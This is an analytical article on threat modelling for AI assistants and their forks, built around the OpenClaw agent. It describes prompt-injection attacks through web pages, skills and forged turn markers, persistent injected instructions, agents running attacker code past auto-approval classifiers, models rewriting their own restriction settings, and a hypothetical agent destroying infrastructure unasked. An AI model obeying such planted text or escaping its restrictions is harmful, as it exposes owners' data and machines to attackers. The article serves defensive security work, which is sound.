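# Threat modelling for deployed AI assistants and the open-source forks made from them

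## What a threat model is, and which parts of an assistant a copy can change

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who might cause it, how they might do it, and who would be harmed. It also covers what needs protecting and which threats its writers take responsibility for addressing. Threat modelling is the practice of working this out early enough to act on it. The method comes from software security, and parts of it are harder to apply to AI assistants, mostly because it is often unclear who is in charge of them.

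An AI assistant consists of a model, which is the trained neural network that produces the text, and software that lets the model read mail, search the web, run commands or remember earlier conversations. Most people use an assistant through an account on a service that a company runs on its own servers. But the code of some assistants, such as OpenClaw, is also public, so anyone can download the assistant and run it at home. Anyone can also make a fork, which is a copy of the code developed separately from the original project, called the upstream. A fork may keep the upstream's protections, break them by accident or remove them on purpose. A threat model for this kind of assistant therefore has to cover both the company's service and an unknown number of copies that no single party controls.

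### The parts of a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft from the web standards body's security group, adds a question about who may use the system or be affected without using it.

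CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives example answers in *AI Red-Teaming Design*. A company lets an assistant read, write and send email and look at private company data. The assets, or things of value, are the data and the mailbox. The actors are outsiders who know something about how the assistant works. Their route is an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant follows as if its user had given them. This is called prompt injection. The harm is that the company's finances, plans or customer details become public or are used against it. CSET lists two possible defences: the assistant ignores malicious prompts in email, and it flags attackers to human support staff.

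Two further parts of a threat model, its assumptions and its scope, often go unwritten. Assumptions are what the analysis takes for granted, for instance that support staff exist and read the alerts. W3C's draft recommends asking what threat would appear if each assumption turned out to be false. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from the software-security foundation, recommends listing assumptions so that someone can challenge them later as the threats change. Scope is the line between the threats a team will handle and those it leaves to others. For example, a team may decide not to handle the threat of a thief with the user's unlocked laptop. The W3C draft says the team must record this as a scoping decision, not as a response to the threat.

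A list of attacks lacks this structure. It names techniques, such as prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning, but how much harm a technique can do depends on what the assistant has access to. An attack that does little to an assistant with no access to anything valuable can be disastrous if the assistant can reach a company's mailbox. Such lists can also grow indefinitely. The W3C draft recommends a manageable set of well-described threats over a very long list that nobody can work through or maintain.

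Describing a threat requires details about the attacker as well as the technique. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) offers useful questions. Is the adversary the user or a third party? What does the adversary want, and why? How many adversaries are there, and how much computing power do they have? Do they know which model they face, can they see inside it, and can they keep trying?

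Definitions differ on whether threat modelling includes ranking the threats. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system. The W3C draft treats scoring as optional and puts it after the team has found the threats and the available responses. The W3C order is more practical for an assistant with public code, because nobody can estimate how likely an attack on a copy is before knowing who runs the copy and what they have changed.

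Red-teaming is a separate activity in which testers act as a system's adversaries would. The threat model comes first and determines which adversaries they should imitate. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it is worried that someone might persuade an employee to open the door, it gives them personnel files instead, because carrying lockpicks would expose them.

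Without that decision, the results are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that a team that writes one successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety policy forbids) and then stops will report a 100 per cent failure rate for the model. If the team adds 99 attempts that don't work, the rate drops to 1 per cent, even though the model is just as vulnerable.

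### Testing the system or testing the model

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI red teams rarely work from an explicit threat model. It argues that a chatbot or an agent is one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers go for the weakest layer. Red-teaming is defined by imitating real adversaries, and a team that attacks only the model, or only the software, does not do that. Security teams already have methods for testing whole systems, such as agreed rules of engagement and procedures for disclosing flaws, and extending these to AI should take less work than building a second set.

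They want AI red teams to profile particular adversaries, including their goals, resources and usual methods. The profiles should draw on intelligence about real attackers and data from the running system, and the team should update them often. The team can then focus on attacks that are both likely and damaging. They cite the jailbreak literature as an example of misplaced effort, because researchers compete for small gains in attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal) without asking whether the attacker could have found the same content through a web search.

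As evidence, they compare 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming, which some of them had collected for an earlier review, and chart which stages of an exercise each group mentions. All the AI papers reported attacking an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, where testers and host agree on goals and limits. Nor did any report scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

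The last two findings are less striking than they look. Papers were placed in the first group because they are about attacking AI, so their focus on attacks is expected. The zero for pre-engagement is harder to dismiss, but it measures only what researchers publish, and a company's red team may plan carefully without writing it up. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats the diagnosis, apparently from the same two literature reviews, so it is not a separate count.

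SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft's red team found a weak link in an AI application that a test of the model alone would have missed. An outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing component, allowed a server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider gets the server to send requests on the outsider's behalf.

The opposing view is that AI is fundamentally different from software and needs its own institutions. Sinha and colleagues report that some proponents want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws. Others want separate bounty programmes with different rules, or fear that treating AI flaws as a cybersecurity problem will impose the wrong structure while the field is still changing quickly. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, argues that models behave unpredictably and are vulnerable to subtle inputs, in ways that standard tests rarely catch.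 Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, which sells AI security products, but the observation is fair.

Specialised methods are still useful. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a system that sends a prompt to a target model, reads the reply, then adjusts and tries again, to find prompt injections before users encounter them. By contrast, CISA's *AI Red Teaming* takes a similar position to Sinha and colleagues. The US cybersecurity agency treats AI red-teaming as a branch of software testing, a field with four decades of experience, and warns evaluators against recreating methods that already exist.

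The two camps are partly answering different questions. Sinha and colleagues have the better case about what to test, because the separatists give no reason why an attacker would target only the model. But the separatists have a point about what happens after a test, and Sinha and colleagues largely concede it. Programmers can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that security engineers have dealt with unfixable flaws before, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Engineers respond by making attacks harder and adding layers of defence around the weak part, which works as long as someone maintains those layers.

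Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testing starts too late. They trace red-teaming back to Prussian war games and describe it as an exercise in critical thinking, which companies have narrowed to a hunt for flaws in models they have already built. They would keep these tests but add "macro-level" red-teaming across seven stages, from a system's inception to its retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the project needs AI at all and how adversaries might exploit it. For most teams, this adds many questions with no obvious stopping point. For a project that plans to publish its code, it is good advice in at least one respect, because publication is a design decision that no later test can reverse.

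### Who controls each part

Sinha and colleagues also note that engineers can build a secure system out of insecure components if they surround them with the right controls. Someone who forks the system can remove those controls without changing the model, which leaves the insecure components unprotected, so it matters which parts a copier gets.

An assistant has six parts worth separating. The first is the model, whose behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Skills are downloadable extensions that add new instructions or code. Default settings, which apply until someone changes them, control things such as whether the assistant asks before sending an email.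 The sixth part is accounts with monitoring, meaning the logins, logs and staff that let an operator notice and block abusers.

Wang and colleagues use a coarser division into model, product and system, where the system includes the monitoring, the engineers and the users. The finer division is necessary here because only some parts can be copied from public code. A copier gets the harness, the default settings and usually the system prompt, but not the staff.

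| Part | Live service | Official self-hosted version | Fork that calls the hosted model | Fork that runs open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The operator, or a provider it pays | The model's provider | The model's provider | Whoever holds the copy |
| System prompt | The operator | Upstream writes it; the person running it can edit it | The fork's maintainer, then the person running it | The fork's maintainer, then the person running it |
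| Harness | The operator | Upstream writes it; the person running it can edit it and decides when to update | The fork's maintainer, then the person running it | The fork's maintainer, then the person running it |
| Skills | The operator decides which ones can load | The person running it | The maintainer bundles some; the person running it adds others | The maintainer bundles some; the person running it adds others |
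| Default settings | The operator | Upstream sets them; the person running it can change them | The maintainer sets them; the person running it can change them | The maintainer sets them; the person running it can change them |
| Accounts and monitoring | The operator | The model's provider, for traffic to the model only | The model's provider, for traffic to the model only | Nobody, unless the maintainer adds them |

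The second column describes an assistant that runs on its owner's machine and sends its requests to a model on a provider's servers. If the owner switches it to open weights, which anyone can download, the first and last entries in that column become the same as those in the fourth.

The defences against CSET's email attack differ across the four cases in the table, although the attacker, the email and the mailbox stay the same. In the live service, the operator can pay for a model that resists hidden instructions, add a filter in the harness and send alerts to a support desk. In the self-hosted version, the model may resist just as well, but there is no support desk, so the alert reaches the owner or nobody. In a fork that calls the hosted model, the maintainer may have deleted the filter because it slowed things down. In a fork on open weights, even the model's resistance depends on whoever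 last trained it. The assumption about support staff is true only for the live service.

The threat of misuse by the user changes even more. The operator of a live service can treat a user as a possible adversary and enforce rules against them. Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker on such a service has a limited number of tries, because the operator may patch the flaw or ban the account. On a self-hosted copy, the user owns the machine and can change or remove any restriction in the harness.

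When a fork uses a hosted model, the model's provider is the last outside party with control over it. The provider can refuse a request or cut off a customer, but it sees only what the harness sends. If the fork's maintainer routes all users through a single key, the provider sees them as one customer. With open weights, this control is lost too. Wang and colleagues say testers should assume that an attacker with the weights can also retrain them, and that a few rounds of retraining are generally enough to break the model's safeguards.

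Repairs spread unevenly as well. The operator of a live service fixes a flaw once for all its users, but the owner of a self-hosted copy has to install the update, and the maintainer of a fork has to notice and merge it. Nobody can recall weights that are already on other people's disks. Even large companies miss each other's repairs. In a case that Sinha and colleagues cite, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, OpenAI patched the flaw, and Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

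So one threat model cannot serve all four cases. It would have to assume both that monitoring exists and that it doesn't, and treat the user as both a possible attacker and the owner. The Threat Modeling Manifesto advises against searching for a single perfect representation and recommends using several, because each may show different problems. Four short models with a common core are easier to keep accurate than one long model full of exceptions.

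Test results for an assistant's safeguards may not apply to a fork. Wang and colleagues advise testing each safeguard separately as well as within the full system, since a strong one may hide the failures of a weak one. An upstream project has an extra reason to do so, because a fork may keep the weak safeguard and drop the strong one.

### Four classes of threat

The table also suggests how to sort the threats, by who acts and on whose copy:

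- Misuse by users is harm that a user deliberately does with the assistant, for example by having it write scam messages. The victims are usually other people.
- Attack by outsiders is harm that a third party does by getting at the assistant through what it reads, installs or connects to. Here the user is typically the victim.
- Flawed derivatives are products made from the project, whether forks, repackagings or rewrites in new code, that keep an old weakness or add a new one. Their makers mean no harm.
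- Copies made for harm are derivatives whose makers do mean it. Some remove restrictions for people who want them gone, and others use a familiar name to infect whoever installs them.

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. In CSET's example, a company assistant with well-meaning users destroys digital infrastructure on its own. This case has no adversary in the usual sense, though Sinha and colleagues see a parallel with how security teams plan for a disloyal employee.

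## Trust boundaries, and how outsiders cross them

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, read and write files, use the web and send messages. It was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot, and spread quickly in January 2026. That month, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) described it as "both a product and an experiment" and warned owners that no setup would be perfectly secure.

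OpenClaw has since published a draft threat model, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which can be compared with what outsiders have done. It covers the assistant, its links to chat apps, and ClawHub, the project's marketplace for skills. It lists five trust boundaries, which are points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and so are natural places for checks.

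### One message and five boundaries

Suppose a friend of the owner sends the assistant a WhatsApp message with a link, asking whether the restaurant on that page is open on Sunday.

The message first reaches the gateway, the program that handles incoming traffic on the owner's machine. The boundary is channel access, and the gateway checks who is writing. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code that expires after an hour, and don't process the message. In group chats, the assistant works only if the group is on an approved list, and usually only when someone mentions the assistant. The gateway doesn't check what an approved sender asks for, so a thief with the friend's phone can get through, as can anyone who fakes an approved number on a channel that permits it.

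The gateway then passes the message to a session, which is one conversation with its own history. It chooses the session by agent, channel and sender, so that the friend's chat stays separate from the owner's. Rules about which tools the agent may use also apply at this stage. But OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that the session key only routes messages and grants no rights, and that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) can also read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway.

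The model has to open the link to answer the question, so it requests a tool call. At the tool-execution boundary, the harness checks the request against the agent's tool policy. It also refuses addresses inside the owner's private network, to prevent the kind of server-side request forgery that Microsoft's red team found through FFmpeg. A shell command would instead run either in a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox, or directly on the computer, subject to any approval rules the owner has set.

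When the page comes back, it crosses the external-content boundary. The harness wraps the text in markers with a random label and adds a notice that the content is untrusted. The model then reads the opening hours along with anything else on the page, so whoever wrote the page can get text to the model without messaging the assistant.

If the agent looks up restaurants with a skill from ClawHub, that skill has already crossed the supply-chain boundary, perhaps days before the friend writes. The marketplace scanned it when its author published it.

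The threat model divides the same path into six data flows: channel to gateway, gateway to agent, agent to tools, agent to outside websites, ClawHub to agent, and agent back to channel. Each flow has its own protection, such as encryption for incoming messages and filtering for replies.

The gateway blocks unknown senders and the harness blocks forbidden tools whatever the model does, but the markers around a web page only work if the model takes them into account.

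The project's documents are also inconsistent about the tool-execution boundary. The threat model's diagram shows the Docker sandbox as the default. The trust-model page says that, by design, the default for a single trusted owner is to run commands directly on the host computer without an approval prompt. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* also lists sandbox mode as off by default. The confusion may come from a setting that uses the sandbox if one is running and the host computer otherwise. A tester who trusted the diagram would assume a sandbox that many installations probably lack.

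The documentation uses the term "trust boundary" inconsistently. The threat model lists five trust boundaries, while the trust-model page specifies one per gateway. On that page, the developers use the term for a group of people who trust one another, and anyone outside the group should have a separate gateway, ideally on a separate machine. Under that definition, session isolation is meant to keep conversations separate, not to stop an attacker.

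### How the threat model groups attacks

OpenClaw classifies threats using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains with outside researchers. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. OpenClaw lists 22 threats under eight tactics, and describes the attack route, affected parts, current mitigations and remaining risk for each.

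Three attack chains then link entries together. In the first, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past ClawHub's checks and collects passwords and keys from the people who install it. In the second, the attacker sends a message containing crafted instructions, bypasses the command-approval system and runs commands on the owner's computer. In the third, the agent fetches a web page, follows instructions hidden in it and sends private data to the attacker.

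The chains are the most useful part for a red team, because an entry that looks tolerable alone may be one step from serious harm. But they depend on the same assumptions as the diagram. The chain that ends in command execution has "bypass exec approval" as its middle step, which an attacker can skip on an installation with approvals switched off.

Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, sorts OpenClaw's threats into seven layers, starting with the model, and likewise counts prompt injection through chat channels as critical. Grouping threats by layer makes it easier to see which component needs work, though grouping them by tactic is better for seeing what an attacker does next.

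### Four incidents in ten days

MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February, covering four cases from 25 January to 3 February.

In the earliest case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read the configuration file, which contained credentials for the owners' connected apps, and could type requests to the agent through its chat window. The agent's skills then gave the researcher full administrative control of the container it ran in. The researcher didn't have to fool the model, because the panels had no working channel-access boundary and the agent obeyed whoever reached it.

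A day later, researchers published a poisoned skill on the marketplace, then called ClawdHub. A hidden prompt in the skill got the agent to run their code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the marketplace's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports over 4,000 downloads within an hour, but its wording leaves unclear whether the downloads were real or the number was part of the deception. The attack crosses the supply-chain boundary and closely matches the first of OpenClaw's attack chains.

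The one-click takeover of 1 February began when the victim opened a link to a malicious page, which used the victim's browser to reach the gateway on the same machine. The attacker could then change OpenClaw's settings, turn off confirmation prompts, leave the sandbox and run commands on the computer itself, all within milliseconds. Keeping the gateway off the internet does not prevent this attack, because the victim's browser is already inside the channel-access boundary. Being able to change the settings then let the attacker remove the tool-execution boundary too.

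In the last case, researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, built a web page with hidden text that imitated the special markers a model uses to tell one part of its input from another. The model treated the text as a genuine instruction and ran a script that added instructions to the agent's future system prompts. From then on, the attacker could send new commands from a remote server. The attack crosses the external-content boundary and then the tool-execution boundary, and it persists after the conversation ends.

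MITRE argues that such cases reveal exploit paths that traditional security models don't cover. That is true of the poisoned skill and the HiddenLayer attack, but an unprotected control panel and a forged browser request are old web security problems that a competent tester of ordinary software would look for. An attacker gains more by exploiting them in OpenClaw, because whoever controls the agent controls everything it has access to. This mix of new and old attacks supports the view of Sinha and colleagues that testers should attack the whole system.

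Researchers found or demonstrated all four cases, so they show what is possible but give little evidence of how often criminals do it. MITRE's table rates most of the techniques as "demonstrated" and only two as "realized", meaning seen in actual attacks. Those two are compromised skills and data theft through the agent's own tools.

Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, writes that the team used the incidents to look for chokepoints, techniques that many attacks have to use. Changing the agent's configuration is one of the common ones. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* rates the remaining risk of configuration tampering as medium, on the grounds that it requires local access. That rating looks too low, because the one-click attacker needed only a link.

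OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a second flaw of this kind. A model under an attacker's influence could save unsafe settings by itself. The developers had listed by hand the settings the model must not change, but the list did not keep up as they added new ones, so the model could change sensitive settings. "Requires local access" is the kind of assumption W3C recommends testing. It fails because the agent has local access and strangers can influence what it does.

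### Why prompt injection resists repair

A language model receives the owner's request, its standing instructions and the text of a web page as one continuous input. It is trained to use context to determine which parts to act on, and attackers write text that causes it to get this wrong. Attackers used to exploit databases in a similar way, by typing commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, but current models have no separate channel for data.

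Training has helped a good deal. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* cites a crowdsourced contest from 2026 in which 0.5 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5 per cent of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the model both carried out the harmful action and concealed it, so the figures leave out harmful actions that the model didn't conceal.

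A low success rate offers less protection when attackers can easily try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5 per cent success rate would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. At 8.5 per cent, the chance would pass 50 per cent after eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once may fail every time, but attackers also learn from their failures. The same OpenClaw page reports that adaptive attackers, who study a defence and adjust to it, still succeed more than 80 per cent of the time against the best defences. This figure and the contest results come from different kinds of test, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much adaptation helps. The gap does suggest that a low success rate for ordinary attacks is a poor guide to how well a system will withstand a determined attacker.

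Content marking is OpenClaw's main defence at this boundary. In the February 2026 version, the harness put outside text between fixed tags. It now uses random markers, so an attacker can't just write the closing tag and continue as if outside the wrapper. It also detects lookalike characters that imitate a marker. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that the harness also strips the special markers that some self-hosted models treat as the start of a new speaker's turn. HiddenLayer relied on forging markers of this sort.

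These changes stop attacks that depend on confusing the model about where the outside text ends, but the model can still recognise text as outside content and be influenced by it. OpenClaw describes the wrapper as "soft guidance", and its *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* reports that people regularly find new ways to escape it. Smaller and older models are also easier to steer, so switching to one to save money increases the risk.

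Memory makes the timing of an attack harder to predict. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes how an attacker could split an instruction into harmless-looking fragments, which the agent saves at different times and later combines. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and skill output in the same way, without recording how far to trust each one, so the agent may later retrieve text without the warning label it arrived with.

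### A security review that ran the attacker's code

Friendly Fire, a test published on 8 July 2026 by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, shows the limits of marking most clearly. They tested whether two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could safely check someone else's code for security problems, a use that both companies advertise. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

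Both agents were in a mode that reduces interruptions. In Claude Code's "auto-mode", a separate AI classifier checks each command. The agent runs those that seem safe, and only the doubtful ones go to a human. Codex's "auto-review" passes requests for extra permissions to a similar classifier. The companies offer these modes as safer alternatives to running with no restrictions.

Milanov and Khlaaf added a harmful program and some misleading files to a copy of a real open-source library, then asked each agent to test the library's security. Both agents ran the program, which let the attacker's code run on the machine doing the testing. The attack was designed for Sonnet 4.6 and worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the misleading files didn't belong to the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed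 source code, but both still ran it.

The misleading text presented the program as a routine part of working on the library, without openly ordering any harm, and such information was relevant to an agent asked to test the library. A rule that outside text counts as data and never as instructions doesn't help much when the data is a false statement about how to do the job. Coding agents seem to trust documentation in general. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the researcher Alon Hertz, who says that agents accept vendors' documentation as fact and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

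Milanov and Khlaaf report that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no number of attempts or success rate, so their test shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often. They stopped once their code was running and didn't try to escape from a sandbox. They also mention a cruder case in which a library's maintainer had planted an instruction to make agents delete code. Claude Code caught it, but some other agents missed it.

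Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, objects that Codex's default settings block the attack. This is compatible with the result, because the researchers switched on the autonomous mode in each otherwise stock install (The Hacker News, 2026). "Out of the box" here means that they added no plug-ins or special configuration, not that the mode is on by default. Vaughan's point is useful to a cautious owner, but less so to a company that wants agents to work through hundreds of libraries overnight, since the autonomous modes exist for that purpose.

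In the AI Now Institute's summary, the researchers draw a much broader conclusion. They argue that nobody can fix the flaw in the model itself, and they advise against using any agent that reads untrusted data while it can run code or reach critical systems. They also doubt sandboxes, citing two published flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. The test supports the advice better than it supports the claim that the model can't be fixed, which rests on an argument about how language models work. Even a sandbox with occasional flaws forces the attacker to find one. For critical infrastructure, though, the advice seems sound, because a single successful attack could do so much harm.

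### Malicious skills

Skills give an outsider a more direct way in, because the user installs the malicious skill. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers published skills on ClawHub under names similar to those of legitimate ones, so that people would install them by mistake. Adversa AI, a security company, reports that the skills contained software to find OpenClaw's credential files and send them to the attackers. It lists the campaign under the same MITRE case number as the poisoned skill of January, although that case describes a demonstration by researchers and ClawHavoc was real theft.

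Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, explains why attacking a skill marketplace is easier than attacking an ordinary software marketplace. Conventional malware often has to get around limits set by a programming language or a container. A malicious skill can contain plain-language instructions for the agent, which already has access to the files, the command line and the passwords. Nothing stops the skill from using the agent's authority, so the attacker doesn't need a software flaw.

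ClawHub's early defences were weak. According to the February threat model, its automatic check searched a skill's name, summary, file paths and other descriptive details for words such as "malware", "password", "token" and "wallet", but did not examine the code. The check would flag a legitimate skill that needed a password, and an attacker could avoid it by choosing different words. The developers themselves called it easy to bypass.

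The current version of ClawHub is much better. It scans each skill's code, uses a language model to look for risky behaviour, and can send the skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines. Publishers need a GitHub account at least 14 days old. These checks should catch known malware and much of the carelessly written malware, and they make it harder to publish hundreds of bad skills from new accounts.

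The scanners still miss malicious skills that are disguised in new ways. The language-model review and the VirusTotal check work only if the marketplace's operator has configured and enabled them. If an attacker takes over a popular skill, users' machines may download a malicious update before the review finishes.

A more basic problem is that harmful code need not be in the package. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team that used a coding project with no obvious malicious content. Claude Code followed the project's normal-looking setup steps, which led it to fetch and run harmful code from elsewhere. The target was not a ClawHub skill, but a scanner that only inspects a skill's files at publication would also miss code fetched this way.

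Scanning would matter less if each skill could reach only what it needed. OpenClaw's developers have listed sandboxing for skills among their most urgent recommendations since February, but according to the current entry, skills still run with all the agent's privileges. A malicious skill that scanning misses can therefore expose everything the agent can reach.

### Approval prompts and tool restrictions

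If an attacker gets past the markers and scanners, an approval prompt still lets a person refuse the command. This works best when the command is clearly unrelated to what the user asked for. Someone who asked about a restaurant's opening hours will probably refuse to upload a password file.

OpenClaw's developers describe approvals as guardrails for what the owner intends, and recommend sandboxes and separate machines for strong isolation. Attackers can disguise a command to resemble an approved one. The harness now unwraps several kinds of disguise before checking, but this does not stop every such attack. An approved command may also load other code that the approval system never examines. The one-click attacker bypassed approvals by turning the prompts off.

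The people who approve an agent's actions are the other weakness. AI Now cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, and notes that Anthropic itself warns of "prompt fatigue" when an agent asks for approval too often. In Friendly Fire, the command on screen would have looked like a security check during a security review, so an owner without a background in security would have had little reason to reject it. Approvals therefore protect best against attacks that look strange, so a skilled attacker will try to make an attack look ordinary.

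Tool restrictions don't depend on anyone's judgement during an attack. An agent without a command line can't run commands, however convincing a malicious web page is. This fits the advice of OpenClaw's developers, who recommend that owners first decide who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and only then consider the model, which they should assume an attacker can manipulate. Of the defences here, restrictions seem most likely to reduce the damage from an injection nobody has seen before.

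Tool restrictions fail when the permitted tools are enough for the attack. Answering the restaurant question requires only the ability to open web pages, but the February threat model notes that an injected agent could use the same tool to send private data to an outside address. The harness blocked addresses on the internal network and allowed the rest of the internet. A list of approved websites would help, and the developers still recommend one, but an assistant limited to that list can't look up a new restaurant. Adversa AI suggests watching for sequences of actions instead. Reading a credentials file may be normal, and sending a web request certainly is, but an agent that sends a request straight after reading credentials should stop and ask.

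The agent also must not be able to change its own restrictions. The flaw in the OSV entry let a manipulated model rewrite settings that were supposed to limit it. A tester should therefore try both to bypass each restriction and to change it from inside the agent.

### What OpenClaw leaves out of scope

The February threat model stated that nothing was explicitly out of scope, but the project's security policy, SECURITY.md, already had a list of exclusions. The earliest short version of OpenClaw's list excludes exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and prompt injection. The list's heading dates from the 30 January revision (OpenClaw, 2026), a few days before the threat model. The threat model rated prompt injection among the most serious threats, even though the security policy told researchers not to report it.

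The security policy has a different purpose from the threat model, because it only determines which reports the developers will treat as flaws in their code. The current threat model states this distinction and refers readers to SECURITY.md for the exclusions. The developers have also narrowed the exclusion for prompt injection, which is now out of scope only if it crosses no other boundary, such as authentication, tool policy or the sandbox. The policy also excludes reports about people who share a gateway without trusting each other, and reports of attacks that begin with write access to the owner's own files.

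There is a good case for such a list. OpenClaw pays no bounties, and its maintainers complain of a flood of AI-generated findings from automated scanners. They already assume the model can be fooled, so a report that someone has fooled it gives them no line of code to change. A report that a fooled model could then rewrite protected settings gives them something to fix, and the OSV entry shows that such reports are accepted. Excluding public exposure is similarly justified, because the developers say plainly that the web interface isn't hardened for the internet, and on an ordinary computer it accepts only local connections unless the owner changes that. The developers have also kept working on prompt injection despite excluding it, as the improvements to content marking show.

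The first objection to the policy concerns the default settings. On an installation with no sandbox and no approval prompts, an injected instruction can run a command on the owner's computer without crossing any boundary that the policy recognises. The policy excludes reports that show only that commands run on the host when the sandbox is off. As a result, the fewer protections an installation has, the fewer attacks on it count as vulnerabilities. An owner who knows nothing about sandboxes is therefore exposed to attacks that nobody treats as bugs.

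Memory produces a similar result. The policy treats the agent's memory files as trusted, and its examples of invalid reports include one in which an attacker writes malicious content into memory and the agent later retrieves it. That is reasonable if the attacker already controls the computer, but in HiddenLayer's attack a web page caused the agent to write the content itself. OpenClaw's policy also requires a report about an installed plug-in to show that the plug-in bypassed a boundary, not just that it behaved maliciously. MITRE's first incident, the exposed control panels, falls under the exclusion for public exposure, although an attacker who found one gained access to almost everything.

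Anthropic and OpenAI draw the same line as volunteers with no budget. AI Now reports that Friendly Fire fell outside both companies' disclosure policies, though the researchers informed them anyway.

On balance, the exclusions are a sensible way to manage a queue of bug reports but a bad way to decide what to test. A red team working for someone who uses OpenClaw should start with the excluded items, because the developers have left those attacks to the owner. The owner still needs a response to each one, since the W3C rule is that a scoping decision is not a response to a threat.

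None of the 22 entries has the owner as the attacker. The closest covers reputational damage from an agent sending offensive or harmful messages, but there too an outsider causes it by prompt injection. The omission is deliberate, because the trust model treats anyone who can change the agent's configuration as trusted. The supply-chain entries cover malicious skills and poisoned updates for a genuine copy of OpenClaw, but no entry covers a derivative, in which OpenClaw itself has been changed.

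Derivatives can copy the threat model along with the code. OpenSoul publishes one under its own name with the same six data flows, including ClawHub. A copied list of threats is a reasonable start, but the derivative has the listed protections only if its maintainers have kept them and the services they depend on.

Trusting the owner is realistic for a self-hosted copy, but a company that runs an assistant for strangers can't trust its users in the same way. OpenClaw's developers advise anyone who hosts several customers to give each one an isolated gateway. This protects the customers from one another, but it doesn't protect outsiders a customer may want to harm.

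## Misuse of the live service by its own users

A company that runs an assistant for the public needs to include its users as possible attackers in its threat model. OpenClaw's threat model leaves this case out. Such an attacker has an account and types requests like everyone else, so they don't have to break in. The people they harm may never find out that an assistant was involved.

### The user as a threat actor

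The term "malicious user" is too vague to plan against because it covers both a bored teenager and an intelligence service. A useful profile gives the user's aims, skill, budget, number of accounts, patience and alternatives.

An operator can work out from misusers' aims who the victims are and what requests to expect. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes misuse of Claude models by suspected state spies, criminals after money, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

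Skill is harder to judge, and the sources disagree about how much it still matters. Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap between lone attackers and well-funded teams, so investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to tell who is behind it. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, came close to the opposite view after reading chat logs that attackers' AI tools had left on computers. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes novices who built tools that technically worked but couldn't improve them, while experts produced far more dangerous ones. The samples may explain part of the disagreement, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases, which would leave out most failed novices, and Talos could only study people careless enough to leave logs. A cautious profile would record what the user can build with the assistant's help and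 whether they could fix it when it breaks.

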